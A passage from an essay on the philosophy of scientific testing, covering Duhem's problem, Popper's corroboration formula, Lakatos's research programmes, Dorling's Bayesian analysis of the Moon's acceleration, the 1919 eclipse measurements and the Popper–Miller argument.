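where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *a* half the length of the orbit, *e* its eccentricity and *c* the speed of light. For Mercury this is about 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Mercury makes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds, and the formula contains nothing that Einstein could have adjusted to get this answer.

Popper's rule against ad hoc rescues could not have distinguished Le Verrier's correct proposal of Neptune from his mistaken proposal of Vulcan, because both made the theory easier to test by specifying where astronomers should look. Gershman (2019) observes that psychologists commonly regard using auxiliary hypotheses to protect a belief as a flaw in reasoning, although one such hypothesis led to the discovery of Neptune.

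### Popper's answer: tests between rivals

In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper accepted that observation can refute only a whole system of theories, and that it is always highly uncertain which part is at fault. He wanted to explain why scientists still often succeed in tracing a refutation to a single hypothesis.

Part of Popper's answer was that scientists treat some assumptions as background knowledge and vary them from one test to the next. Suppose a prediction fails with one kind of telescope and again with an instrument that works on different principles. Either the theory is false, or both sets of assumptions about the instruments are. If each set has an independent one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a hundred. With a third such set, the chance that all three are wrong would be one in a thousand. Repeating the test with the same telescope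 would not reduce the chance in this way, because the same mistake could explain every failure.

Popper thought it even more important to design crucial tests between a new hypothesis and a rival, in which both rely on the same background knowledge. In Foucault's experiment, the projectile theory and the wave theory both relied on the rotating mirror. Neither side could save its theory by claiming that the mirror distorted the result, unless it could explain why the distortion favoured the other side. Popper complained that Duhem had shown only that a crucial test cannot *prove* a theory, and had never discussed using one to refute a theory.

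This is a good reply for assumptions that the rivals share. But the projectile theory also assumed that water attracts the projectiles. The wave theory did not need this assumption, so Foucault's test could not show whether it or the projectile hypothesis itself was false. Popper admitted that scientists may "condemn an innocent hypothesis". He regarded each decision about blame as a new hypothesis that scientists have to test by its consequences, and he said there was no routine procedure for making these decisions. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), a more recent defence of his approach, argues that scientists can also measure how well the auxiliary hypotheses have stood up to tests, and use this to decide what to do after a failure. It maintains that Popper's method then handles Duhem's problem as well as the Bayesian methods do.

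### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos proposed in 1970, against Popper, that scientists should evaluate a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. A programme has a *hard core*, which its supporters agree not to change, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which they may change when a prediction fails (Hartmann, 2024, *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*). In the Newtonian programme, the laws of motion and gravitation were the hard core, and the number of planets belonged to the protective belt.

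Supporters of a research programme therefore always blame its protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, and change that. The programme is *progressive* if the changes predict new facts and at least some of these predictions turn out to be true. It is *degenerating* if the changes only make the theory fit results that people already know. The proposal of Neptune was a progressive change. The proposal of Vulcan also predicted a new fact, but astronomers did not find the planet. Einstein's programme predicted that the Sun bends starlight, and British astronomers reported this effect after the eclipse of 1919.

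Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit is an awkward case for Lakatos, because astronomers had known about the 43-arcsecond discrepancy for more than fifty years. Lakatos's student Elie Zahar suggested that a fact should count as new if scientists did not use it in building the theory, and Lakatos accepted the change. Under this definition, however, people may need to know how a theory was invented before they can agree on how strongly a result supports it.

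Lakatos's standard works best in hindsight. In 1859 the search for Vulcan looked like the search for Neptune. He let scientists continue a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record, since it might recover. Mayo (1996) notes in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* that Lakatos also conceded that scientists can defend any hard core in a progressive way. If so, we can use the standard to judge how a programme has been doing, but not to show that its hard core is false.

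### Dorling's calculation for the Moon

Bayes' rule offers a way to calculate how much to blame each assumption for a failed prediction. The philosopher Jon Dorling applied it to a real case in 1979, and in more detail in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). He chose the case because scientists had first taken the same data to support Newton's theory and then to conflict with it.

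Ancient records of eclipses suggest that the Moon has been speeding up slightly. Laplace derived an acceleration of the right size from Newton's theory, which astronomers celebrated as a great success. In the 1850s Adams corrected a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and Newton's theory then accounted for only about half of the acceleration. Astronomers treated the shortfall as a minor embarrassment. They suggested that something, such as friction from the tides, was slowing the Earth's rotation. Because astronomers measured time by the Earth's rotation, a slowing Earth would make the Moon appear to speed up.

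Dorling asked whether it was reasonable for them to count the success heavily and the failure hardly at all. Let T be the relevant part of Newton's theory, and let H be the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing affects the Earth's rotation enough to matter. He estimated that a typical astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.6, and treated them as independent. He then estimated how probable the observed acceleration was in each case:

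- If T and H are both true, the observed acceleration is impossible.
- If H is false, some poorly understood influence is at work. The chance that it would produce an effect of the right size and direction is about 1 in 20, whether or not T is true.
- If T is false and H is true, a rival theory of gravity has to explain the acceleration. Dorling thought that only about 2% of the probability of all rivals belonged to theories that would produce an effect of this kind. Such a theory would again have a 1 in 20 chance of getting the size right, which gives 1 in 1,000.

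Multiplying the starting probability of each case by the probability of the result gives:

| Case | Probability beforehand | Probability of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, H true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, H false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| T false, H true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| T false, H false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. The two cases in which T is true contribute 0.018, so the new probability of T is 0.018/0.02006, or about 0.897. The two cases in which H is true contribute 0.00006, so the new probability of H is about 0.003. The failure barely changes confidence in Newton's theory but leaves almost none in the assumption about the Earth's rotation. Astronomers now know that this assumption was wrong, because the tides are slowing the Earth.

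The figure of 1 in 20 does not affect the final probabilities here. It appears in every nonzero product, so replacing it with 1 in 2 would multiply them all by ten and leave their ratios unchanged. It would have mattered if Laplace had been right, because a theory that predicts exactly what others would get right only one time in twenty gains support by a factor of about twenty.

### Why the rivals matter most

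Dorling changed the starting figures and showed that T survived mostly for reasons other than its higher starting probability than H's. The first three rows of the table below are his. The last row repeats the second, except that *every* rival theory is assumed to explain the result.

| T before | H before | Share of rivals that explain the result | T after | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2% | 0.897 | 0.003 |
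| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 2% | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.91 |

In the third row H begins far ahead of T, yet H takes nearly all the blame. In the last row T takes it. The likelihood ratio of the result for T explains why. It is

1 / (1 + *r* × odds on H)

where *r* is the share of rivals that would explain the result without giving up H. If *r* is 2% and the odds on H are 3 to 2, the ratio is 1/1.03, so the odds on T fall by only 3%. If few rivals can explain the result, giving up T would not help to explain it either. A scientist would still have to give up H, and having done that no longer has a reason to doubt T.

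Dorling defended the 2% with an argument from physics. Like Newton's theory, most of its serious alternatives have equations of motion that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so they do not produce a steady acceleration of this kind. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could produce one, but it was generally far too large.

He thought that refutations do more damage in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. When they rose instead, Marxists could give up an auxiliary hypothesis, but nearly all the rival theories had predicted the rise, so *r* in the formula was close to 100%.

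The calculation also explains why astronomers tolerated the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for half a century and then treated it as powerful evidence against Newton's theory. In 1915 a rival theory explained the anomaly, although the observations had not changed much.

### Objections from Mayo and Strevens

Mayo, an American philosopher of statistics, calls this "Dorling's homework problem" because the historian already knows that astronomers blamed H and has to find probabilities that lead to this answer. If we swap the figures for T and H, the same method leads us to blame Newton's theory. In her view, this only replaces Duhem's question with the question of which probabilities are correct. She also thinks that 0.1 is a low probability to reserve for every alternative to Newton's theory, including those that nobody had thought of. She finds it artificial to ask how strongly astronomers would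 have expected the acceleration before they knew about it.

Mayo's own account relies on testing each assumption. Astronomers may blame the theory only if they have ruled out an error in the auxiliary hypothesis, which requires the hypothesis to have passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. The hypothesis about the Earth's rotation had passed no such test, so they were right not to blame Newton's theory. But by the same standard they could not yet blame the hypothesis either, because they had no positive evidence that the tides were slowing the Earth. Mayo therefore regards a probability of 0.003 as far too low for a hypothesis when the only evidence against it was the anomaly itself.

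Her complaint about fitting the figures is only partly fair. Dorling varied them, and H took most of the blame in each of his cases. Swapping the figures for T and H also means swapping the claims about what the rivals can explain, and Dorling had physical reasons for those claims in the Moon's case. But her main point stands, because the calculation shows what someone with certain opinions should conclude, and a scientist who wants to change other people's opinions has to measure tidal friction.

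Strevens raised a different objection in 2001. He argued that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem cannot be solved, because it starts from the probabilities of the result given the theory and given its negation, which already determine how the result bears on the theory. He proposed calculating only the effect of learning that T and H are not both true. To do this, we cross out the first case in Dorling's table and divide each remaining starting probability by their sum, 0.46. The probability of T becomes 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78, and that of H becomes 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13.

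On Strevens's calculation, the hypothesis that was more probable at the start loses less probability. When T begins at 0.6 and H at 0.9, his method reduces T to 0.13 and H only to 0.78, while Dorling's leaves T at 0.56 and reduces H to 0.067. The figures differ because Strevens measures only the effect of the logical conflict, whereas Dorling also includes the rivals' failure to explain the result. A scientist deciding what to believe has to consider both, and so needs an estimate of the rivals like Dorling's, even though that is the most disputable number in his calculation.

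### Comparing whole systems

Another approach is to compare complete packages of theory and auxiliary hypotheses instead of asking which assumption is to blame. *Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) recasts Popper's falsification in this way. On Costa's account, scientists eliminate a theory when its probability becomes negligible compared with that of a rival, rather than because it contradicts an observation. The comparison uses the probability that each package gives to the data, averaged over all the values its adjustable quantities might have had. A package that fits the data only after careful adjustment therefore scores badly.

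For Uranus, Costa follows the American physicist E. T. Jaynes and compares "there is another planet" with "the discrepancies are random errors". The likelihood ratio in favour of the planet is

(1 + *λ*)^(−1/2) × exp(½ *z*² × *λ*/(1 + *λ*))

Here *z* measures how clearly the discrepancies show the pattern a planet would cause, in units of the measurement error, and *λ* measures how widely scientists' guesses about the strength of its pull varied. Suppose the guesses covered a range ten times the measurement error, so that *λ* is 100. If there is no sign of the pattern, *z* is 0 and the ratio is about 0.1, which counts against the planet by a factor of ten. If *z* is 5, the ratio is about 24,000 in the planet's favour.

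This shows why the planet was a much better explanation than random error. This comparison does not test Newton's law, because both explanations assume it. Comparing Newton's theory with a rival would require calculating how well another law of gravity predicted the motion of Uranus.

Costa's treatment of Mercury does include a rival, general relativity, which predicts the observed 43 arcseconds. If Vulcan could have added or subtracted arcseconds, with values around zero the most likely and a typical size of 20, general relativity is favoured by a factor of about 400. Costa then adds the unsuccessful searches for Vulcan, assuming they limited its effect to around 5 arcseconds, and the factor rises to more than half a billion billion.

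The size of this number should not be taken seriously, because it comes from assuming that the searches had practically no chance of missing enough matter to explain the 43 arcseconds. If we allow a 1% chance that they would have missed it, for example because it was a thin ring of dust, the factor falls to about 40,000. That is still decisive evidence against Newton's theory with Vulcan or a ring of dust added. To reject Newton's theory itself, scientists must also believe that no other auxiliary hypothesis would have saved it, and Costa's argument relies on their having considered the best one available.

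Costa also uses the method to restate Lakatos's distinction. A programme progresses when a change in its auxiliary hypotheses raises the average probability it gives to the data, and degenerates when the change lowers it. Two of Lakatos's students, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, helped popularise Dorling's solution, but Hartmann doubts that it would have impressed Lakatos. Lakatos thought that Carnap's inductive logic had become a degenerating programme, occupied with problems of its own making, and he wrote that attempts to reconstruct the history of science with probabilities had never even started.

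Hartmann replies that Bayesianism is a progressive programme mainly because it helps with new questions about scientific method, rather than because of its historical reconstructions. One such question is whether failing to find an alternative to a theory counts in its favour. Suppose the number of theories that could explain the data is equally likely to be one or ten. If it is one, scientists are certain to find no alternative, and their theory is true. If it is ten, they have a 50% chance of finding no alternative, and their theory has a 10% chance of being true. The theory's probability is therefore 0.55 before the search for alternatives and 0.70 if the search finds none.

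Such an argument could help justify Dorling's low estimate for the rivals, but the size of the effect depends on guesses about how many theories remain undiscovered. Hartmann also acknowledges that standard Bayesian methods have trouble with new theories, because these methods require a probability for every possibility in advance. When Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit in 1859, nobody could have assigned a probability to general relativity. An astronomer using Dorling's method would have had to estimate how much of the probability of Newton's rivals belonged to theories no one had yet invented.

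## What a theory gains by surviving a severe test

Dorling measured a theory's standing by its probability, which Popper thought was a mistake. Popper proposed judging a theory by the severity of the tests it had passed, and the theories that do best by this standard often looked improbable beforehand.

### Why Popper preferred improbable theories

Popper wanted theories that rule out a lot, even though this makes them less probable. He measured a statement's *content*, meaning how much it rules out, as 1 minus its probability. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 30% and the chance of rain at noon tomorrow is 5%, "rain tomorrow" has a content of 0.7 and "rain at noon tomorrow" has a content of 0.95.

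A scientist who cared only about being right would therefore say as little as possible. Popper used this point against the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Probability* (1921) treated the support for a theory as a probability. Keynes had noted that narrowing a generalization makes it more probable, so "All European swans are white" is more probable than "All swans are white". Popper accepted this but thought it counted against Keynes. If a theory were better for being more probable, he argued, the best theory would go as little as possible beyond the observations, and having no theory would be safest. Keynes also wanted a theory's instances to be as varied as possible, but a theory with instances in many fields has to be broad, and so improbable.

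The Finnish philosopher Eino Kaila agreed with Popper that scientists should prefer theories with few auxiliary hypotheses. Kaila preferred them because they have fewer opportunities to clash with reality, whereas Popper preferred them because they are easier to test and so have more opportunities to clash with it.

Popper's argument shows that probability cannot be the only thing scientists want from a theory, but not that they should be indifferent to it. Someone who buys a map wants it to be both detailed and accurate.

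### Corroboration as a dated report

Popper thought that the number of favourable instances is a poor measure of how well a theory has done. He judged the American physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron to be better corroborated than "All crows are black", although people have seen black crows far more often than they have measured the charge. A precise number can turn out wrong in many more ways than a colour can. The first few tests a theory passes raise its corroboration a lot and further tests of the same kind hardly at all, but a success in a new field can raise it considerably again.

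For Popper, a test is severe if the theory will probably fail it, judging by what scientists accept without question at the time. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, he compared the tester to an unfair examiner who sets out to fail the candidate. He admitted that no formula can measure whether a scientist is really trying to refute the theory.

A theory's corroboration also depends on when it is assessed, because it is relative to the observations accepted so far. "All swans are white" was well corroborated in Europe in 1600 and is not now, but it was false all along. Popper therefore rejected the proposal, which he attributed to the pragmatists, to define truth as success. A later observation can refute a well-corroborated theory, but Popper thought later observations could not restore a refuted one, because he generally regarded a well-tested refutation as final.

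### The formula

Popper at first thought that one could compare theories only roughly, but he later found a formula. If *h* is the theory and *e* is the result of a genuine attempt to refute it, the degree of corroboration is

C(*h*,*e*) = [P(*e*|*h*) − P(*e*)] / [P(*e*|*h*) − P(*e* and *h*) + P(*e*)]

Here P(*e*) is how probable the result was on background knowledge alone, and P(*e*|*h*) is how probable it was if the theory is true.

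If a theory entails the result, P(*e*|*h*) is 1, and if the theory had a negligible probability beforehand, P(*e* and *h*) is practically 0. The formula then reduces to (1 − P(*e*)) / (1 + P(*e*)). If the result had a 50% chance, the score is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. If it had only a 1% chance, the score is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. A theory that rules out the result scores −1. A theory that makes the result neither more nor less probable scores 0, so Adler's thousand cases would not have corroborated his theory.

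Even if astronomers had already been certain that there was another planet, a planet placed at random along the zodiac would have had only a 2 in 360 chance of lying within a degree of the position Le Verrier predicted. The discovery of Neptune therefore gives a very high corroboration, about 0.99.

Corroboration does not behave like a probability. Suppose it does rain at noon tomorrow. Both forecasts are then certainly true, so both have probability 1. But "rain at noon" scores 0.95 and "rain tomorrow" only 0.70, because a day with rain need not have rain at noon. The calculation for the second forecast is:

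- P(*e*|*h*) = 0.05/0.3 = 0.167
- C = (0.167 − 0.05) / (0.167 − 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.117/0.167 = 0.70

By the rules of probability, a claim can never be more probable than something that follows from it. Popper wanted a measure, which he called degree of corroboration, that could rate the stronger claim higher. His scientific example was Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which implies Augustin Fresnel's older wave theory of light. When Heinrich Hertz produced electric waves in the laboratory, he tested a part of Maxwell's theory that Fresnel's lacks. Maxwell's theory then became better corroborated than Fresnel's, though it could not be more probable.

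The formula is closer to Bayes' rule than this contrast suggests. When a theory's starting probability is negligible, P(*e*) is practically the probability of the result if the theory is false. If *L* is the likelihood ratio, the corroboration is then (*L* − 1)/(*L* + 1). A ratio of 2 gives the 0.33 above and a ratio of 100 gives the 0.98. With a ratio of 100, a Bayesian multiplies the old odds by 100, so odds of one to a billion become one to ten million and the theory is still almost certainly false. For Popper, the theory has done extremely well, and he readily added that interesting theories always have negligible probabilities.

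### The eclipse of 1919

Popper's favourite severe test was the measurement of how much the Sun bends starlight, which made Einstein famous. General relativity implies that light from a star bends as it passes the edge of the Sun by an angle of 4*GM*/(*c*²*R*), where *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius. This is about 1.75 arcseconds. If light is instead made of particles that fall according to Newton's laws, the angle is half as large, about 0.87 arcseconds. If gravity does not affect light, the angle is zero. Stars near the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so astronomers photograph them then and compare the plates with photographs of the same stars in the night sky.

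Two British expeditions photographed the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham went to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson went to Sobral in Brazil. *A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (2020) gives the measured deflections, and *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) gives the number of useful plates. The last column is calculated from these figures, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and that the measurement from the Sobral astrographic telescope, for which the first source gives no margin of error, was as uncertain as the one from Príncipe.

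| Instrument | Useful plates | Deflection (arcseconds) | Likelihood ratio, Einstein to Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Príncipe astrographic | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.30 | 19 to 1 |
| Sobral 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.16 | 10 billion to 1 |
| Sobral astrographic | 16 | 0.93 | 1 to 41 |

Clouds ruined most of the Príncipe plates, and the two that Eddington could use showed only five stars. At Sobral the sky was clear, but the images from the main telescope were blurred. The astronomers set aside that telescope's result, which was close to the Newtonian value.

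Critics have suspected Eddington, who admired Einstein's theory, of discarding the plates because he disliked their result. If so, the test would not have been severe, because no result could have counted against Einstein. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) rejects the charge. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, directed the analysis of the Sobral plates at Greenwich and decided to discard them in consultation with Davidson. Dyson did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory, and Davidson, who had operated the telescope, had judged it untrustworthy before anyone analysed the data.

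The Sun had also heated the mirror that directed light into the telescope, which changed the focus and gave a physical reason to doubt the plates. A change of focus can enlarge the whole picture, which moves the star images outwards much as the bending of light does. Dyson and his colleagues could not tell whether the scale had really changed or the images had only blurred. According to *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), by the physicist Daniel Kennefick, another treatment of the scale brings the deflection from these plates much closer to the results from the other two instruments. Astronomers re-measured the plates in 1979 and obtained a deflection of about 1.55 arcseconds.

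The calculation in the table suggests that the decision mattered less than the critics suppose. The Príncipe results alone would have been too weak to outweigh the blurred plates. The results from the 4-inch telescope are strong enough, but their ratio of ten billion is not credible, because astronomers easily underestimate their errors. If the true uncertainty was twice as large, the ratio falls to about 300. All three instruments together, with the suspect one included at face value, then favour Einstein by about 145 to 1. Popper also required an effect that others can reproduce, and American astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1922 from Australia found a deflection of about 1.7 arcseconds.

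How well this corroborated general relativity by Popper's formula depends on P(*e*). Someone who thought the three possible outcomes equally likely beforehand would put P(*e*) at 1/3, which gives a corroboration of 0.5. Someone confident enough in older physics to give Einstein's value only a 1% chance would get 0.98. Popper held the second kind of view. He wrote that nobody had thought of such an effect before, but later conceded in a note that Johann von Soldner, a German astronomer, had calculated the Newtonian bending in 1801. The degree of corroboration therefore depends on prior expectations, about which people can reasonably disagree.

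### Does it matter that the theory came first?

Many people think the light-bending result is stronger evidence because it came after the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces this view to a dispute in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries over theories about things nobody can see. Critics complained that one can always adjust such a theory to fit the data. John Herschel and Whewell answered that a theory deserves belief when it correctly predicts phenomena that nobody has yet observed.

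Keynes thought that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He held that the support for a hypothesis depends on the number of instances and how they resemble each other, and that it makes no difference whether someone proposed the hypothesis before or after examining them.

The chapter *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (2021) opens with a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that explains both views. He suggested that people value prediction because they do not trust the theorist, who may have adjusted the theory to fit known facts. But when the prediction comes first, the experimenter knows which answer the theory requires, and Eddington is suspected of bias for this reason. Le Verrier could not have been biased towards Einstein's theory when he measured Mercury's orbit, because Einstein had not yet been born.

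The historian Stephen Brush examined whether physicists gave extra credit for prediction by comparing how they treated light bending, which Einstein had predicted, with how they treated the drift of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about. As the philosopher Peter Achinstein summarises Brush's research in *Explanation v. Prediction*, scientists do not in general regard a newly predicted phenomenon as better evidence than a known one that the theory explains. The eclipse observations of light bending did attract enormous publicity, and physicists who had ignored relativity had to form an opinion of it. Brush (2010), in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, also makes Duhem's point that some other hypothesis might have yielded the same successful prediction.

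Brush's finding is a problem for Popper's formula. By 1915 the 43 arcseconds were part of background knowledge, so P(*e*) was practically 1 and, by the formula, Mercury added nothing to the corroboration of general relativity. Physicists thought it added a great deal. One could repair the formula by calculating P(*e*) from background knowledge that excludes the known result. That seems right when, as here, the theory had nothing Einstein could adjust. Severity then depends on whether the theory could have failed to fit the result, and the date of the observation is only a rough guide to that.

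### Why act on the best-tested theory?

Suppose that an engineer designing an aeroplane has to choose between two laws of falling bodies. One is the ordinary law. The other is the same until next Tuesday, when the acceleration of a falling body will start to increase as the cube of the time it has been falling. The example adapts one from Worrall's *Why both Popper and Watkins fail to solve the problem of induction*. Worrall thinks it would be criminally irresponsible to put passengers on an aeroplane built on such a supposition.

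Every observation made so far agrees with both laws. If both start with a negligible probability, Popper's formula also gives them the same score, since both entail the observed results. Popper could object that the clause about Tuesday is ad hoc, but the engineer wants to know what will happen on Tuesday. Avoiding ad hoc clauses helps only if theories without them are more likely to be right about the future.

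The American philosopher Wesley Salmon put a dilemma to Popper at a conference in London in 1965, and in *Rational Prediction* (Salmon, 1981) he developed it into the best-known objection to Popper. If a theory's good record is a reason to expect it to succeed in future, corroboration involves induction, which Popper claimed to have eliminated. If it is not, science gives no guidance about what to do.

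Salmon distinguished several reasons for making predictions. In his example, a physicist on an aeroplane asked a boy with a helium balloon which way it would move when the plane accelerated. The boy and several adults expected it to move backwards. The physicist predicted it would move forwards, bet a stewardess that he was right, and won. His prediction satisfied the boy's curiosity and tested the theory that loose objects always move to the back of the cabin, but someone placing a bet makes a prediction in order to be right. Salmon allowed that Popper might be able to explain which theories to prefer for testing, but denied that he had explained which to prefer for betting.

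Hilary Putnam raised a similar objection in *The ‘corroboration’ of theories* (2010), first published in 1974. He argued that when scientists accept a law, they are recommending that other people rely on it, often in practical matters. An account of science that omits this recommendation omits much of why people care about science.

Popper said that corroboration was a report on a theory's past performance and "could not be used to predict future performance". Yet he also advised acting on the best-tested theory. His colleague J. W. N. Watkins defended this advice in 1968, arguing that if a person has to choose between two hypotheses and the stakes are the same either way, it is rational to choose the better corroborated one because there is "nothing else to go on". Salmon replied that one could also toss a coin or choose the hypothesis with fewer letters in it. Watkins must have meant that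 there is no other *rational* basis for choosing, but that assumes corroboration is a rational basis, which is what he had to show.

Popper answered that nobody should *rely* on any theory, since no theory is provably true, but that one should *prefer* the best tested, because nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon pointed out that a sceptic who thinks no method of prediction is justified could agree, but would say the same of believing Chinese fortune cookies. Popper then argued that a practical proposal has to survive criticism, and that critics will use the best-tested theories because the rational decision is to use critical methods that have themselves survived severe criticism. Salmon replied that he was criticising exactly that recommendation, so Popper could not assume that it had survived.

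Salmon's paper is most useful for its distinction between predictive *content* and predictive *import*. A "No smoking" sign contains no statement about the future, so it has no predictive content, but it has predictive import because it can affect whether people smoke in the room. Popper was right that a report on past tests has no predictive content. But the rule "When you have to act, use the theory with the best test record" determines which predictions people act on, and Popper gave no reason to expect better results from this rule than from its opposite.

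David Miller, a British philosopher who had been Popper's assistant, took a harder line and rejected the request for reasons. In an exchange of letters with Jonathan Lieberson in the *New York Review of Books*, he called it "utterly pointless" to demand that Popper's method justify its own success, and asked why anyone should think that testing cannot help people find the truth. Lieberson replied that he was asking for reasons, not proof. Miller's position is at least consistent, and testing does remove false theories, but it does not remove the law about Tuesday before Tuesday comes.

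Popper's sympathisers have continued to disagree about how to answer the pragmatic problem of induction. Watkins later argued that evidence can show, without induction, that trusting corroborated theories does better over the whole of human history than trusting uncorroborated ones. *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* (1989) objects that nobody has to act in the past, and that Watkins's argument about the future presupposes induction. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, finds Popper's practical advice inconsistent with his rejection of induction, and thinks that a follower of Popper should also treat the practical problem through criticism alone.

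### Lakatos's request and the definition of closeness to truth

Lakatos thought that Popper should accept a modest principle of induction. He argued in 1974 that without one, science is a game in which theories earn points that have no connection to truth. He asked Popper to conjecture that better corroborated theories are, on the whole, closer to the truth. Popper came close to accepting this when he allowed, in his replies to his critics, that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in his assumption that reality is in some respects similar to what science describes. Lakatos's principle is no better proven than the one Popper had attacked in Reichenbach, but a defender of Popper who rejects it cannot answer the engineer.

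The principle also needs a definition of closeness to truth, and the one Popper published in 1963 does not work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted one theory as closer to the truth than another if it has all the other's true consequences and no false ones that the other lacks, and is strictly better in at least one of these respects. In 1974 Miller and the Czech philosopher Pavel Tichý independently showed that no false theory can be closer than another by this definition. Suppose theory A implies that planets move in circles, and B adds the truth that Neptune exists. B ought to be closer, but it also implies "Planets move in circles and Neptune exists", which is false and which A does not imply. Removing a falsehood fails too. Suppose instead that A implies both that planets move in circles and that the Moon is made of cheese, and B keeps only the circles.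 Then A implies "If planets move in circles, the Moon is made of cheese", which is true in standard logic because planets do not move in circles. B does not imply it, so B lacks one of A's true consequences. Scientists mostly compare theories that are false in some detail, so the definition fails for most of the comparisons they make. Popper accepted the proof, suggested that closeness might depend on the problem one is trying to solve, and kept closeness to truth as an informal guide.

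### The Popper–Miller argument

Besides defending corroboration, Popper tried to show that probability theory, which his opponents relied on, contains no induction. Popper and Miller (1983) presented the argument in a two-page *Nature* paper, *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*.

They measured the support that evidence gives a theory by the rise in the theory's probability, and split the theory into two parts. One part is "the theory or the evidence", meaning that at least one of them is true. The other is "if the evidence, then the theory". Together these say exactly what the theory says, and the changes in their probabilities always add up to the change in the theory's own. When someone learns the evidence *e*, the probability of the "or" part rises to 1, and the probability of the "if" part changes by

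−(1 − P(*e*)) × (1 − P(*h*|*e*))

which can never be positive.

In an example using Carnap's world of three swans and his preferred weighting, the theory is that all three swans are white and the evidence is that the first two are. The theory implies the evidence, so the "or" part is just the evidence.

| Claim | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three swans are white | 1/4 | 3/4 | +1/2 |
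| The first two are white | 1/3 | 1 | +2/3 |
| If the first two are white, so is the third | 11/12 | 3/4 | −1/6 |
| The third is white | 1/2 | 3/4 | +1/4 |

Popper and Miller took the "if" claim in the third row to be the part of the theory that goes beyond the evidence. Evidence never supports this part and usually counts against it. Any support for the theory comes from the part that follows deductively from the evidence, so in their view there is no inductive support. *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988) quotes their verdict that the result is "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of probability".

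The arithmetic is correct, and nearly all commentators accept it but reject the interpretation. Intellectual Mathematics explains why. Popper and Miller divide a theory into two parts, one of which is supposed to contain everything new, but most of what the theory implies beyond the evidence follows only from the two parts combined. For example, "the third swan is white" goes beyond the evidence about the first two swans, and the theory implies it. Its probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4, yet it is not in the part that is supposed to contain everything new. Popper and Miller conceded the facts about such examples, but replied that believers in induction had to find a better way of describing what goes beyond the evidence.

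Under the weighting that Carnap rejected, two white swans leave the probability that the third is white at 1/2. The probability of the "if" claim still falls, from 7/8 to 1/2, which is further than it falls when people do learn about the next swan from earlier ones. Since the probability falls in both cases, its fall cannot show that learning never happens.

*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) connects the result with a familiar oddity of probability, that evidence can support a claim without supporting its consequences. Seeing two white swans supports "All three are white", which implies "If those two are white, all three are", but it lowers the probability of the "if" claim. Hempel had kept the principle that support passes to consequences, and giving it up is no great loss.

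The rise in the last row still depends on Carnap's choice of weighting, so the Bayesian answer defeats the 1983 proof without justifying induction. Many scientists are untroubled by this. The survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, August 2026) states that "Popper was wrong" to deny that evidence can confirm hypotheses. Ross King built a robot called Adam, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to discriminate between them, ran the experiments, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. He argues that evidence commonly raises or lowers rational confidence in a hypothesis without settling whether it is true. Like Duhem, he thinks a failed prediction is seldom decisive.

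King nevertheless credits Popper with seeing the value of risky predictions and severe tests. When a risky prediction succeeds, the result has a large likelihood ratio, which also gives it a high score in Popper's formula. King and Popper would therefore often choose the same experiment but disagree about what to record afterwards. Popper would also have asked where Adam got its starting probabilities. King answers that a hypothesis's starting probability reflects scientific background knowledge, the language used to state the hypothesis, and assumptions about which structures are natural.

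## Testing theories that predict only probabilities

A theory can fail a severe test only if it rules out some possible results. Many scientific theories predict only probabilities, so they don't seem to rule out any. For example, genetics gives the proportion of a plant's offspring that will have white flowers, and physics gives the chance that an atom will decay within an hour.

### Why no run of tosses contradicts a probability

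If someone tests the hypothesis "This coin lands heads half the time" by tossing the coin 20 times and gets 20 heads, the result is surprising but does not contradict the hypothesis. A fair coin does this about once in a million sets of 20 tosses. Popper pointed out that the hypothesis even leads us to expect such runs, because a long enough series of tosses with a fair coin will almost certainly contain one. Many such runs would not contradict it either, since together they amount to one longer improbable run.

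Observation cannot verify the hypothesis either. A coin that lands heads in exactly half of a million tosses may still have a 50.01% chance of heads. The hypothesis is therefore neither verifiable nor strictly falsifiable, yet physicists routinely test and reject hypotheses of this kind. Popper admitted that this looked like a "fatal blow" to his ideas on method.

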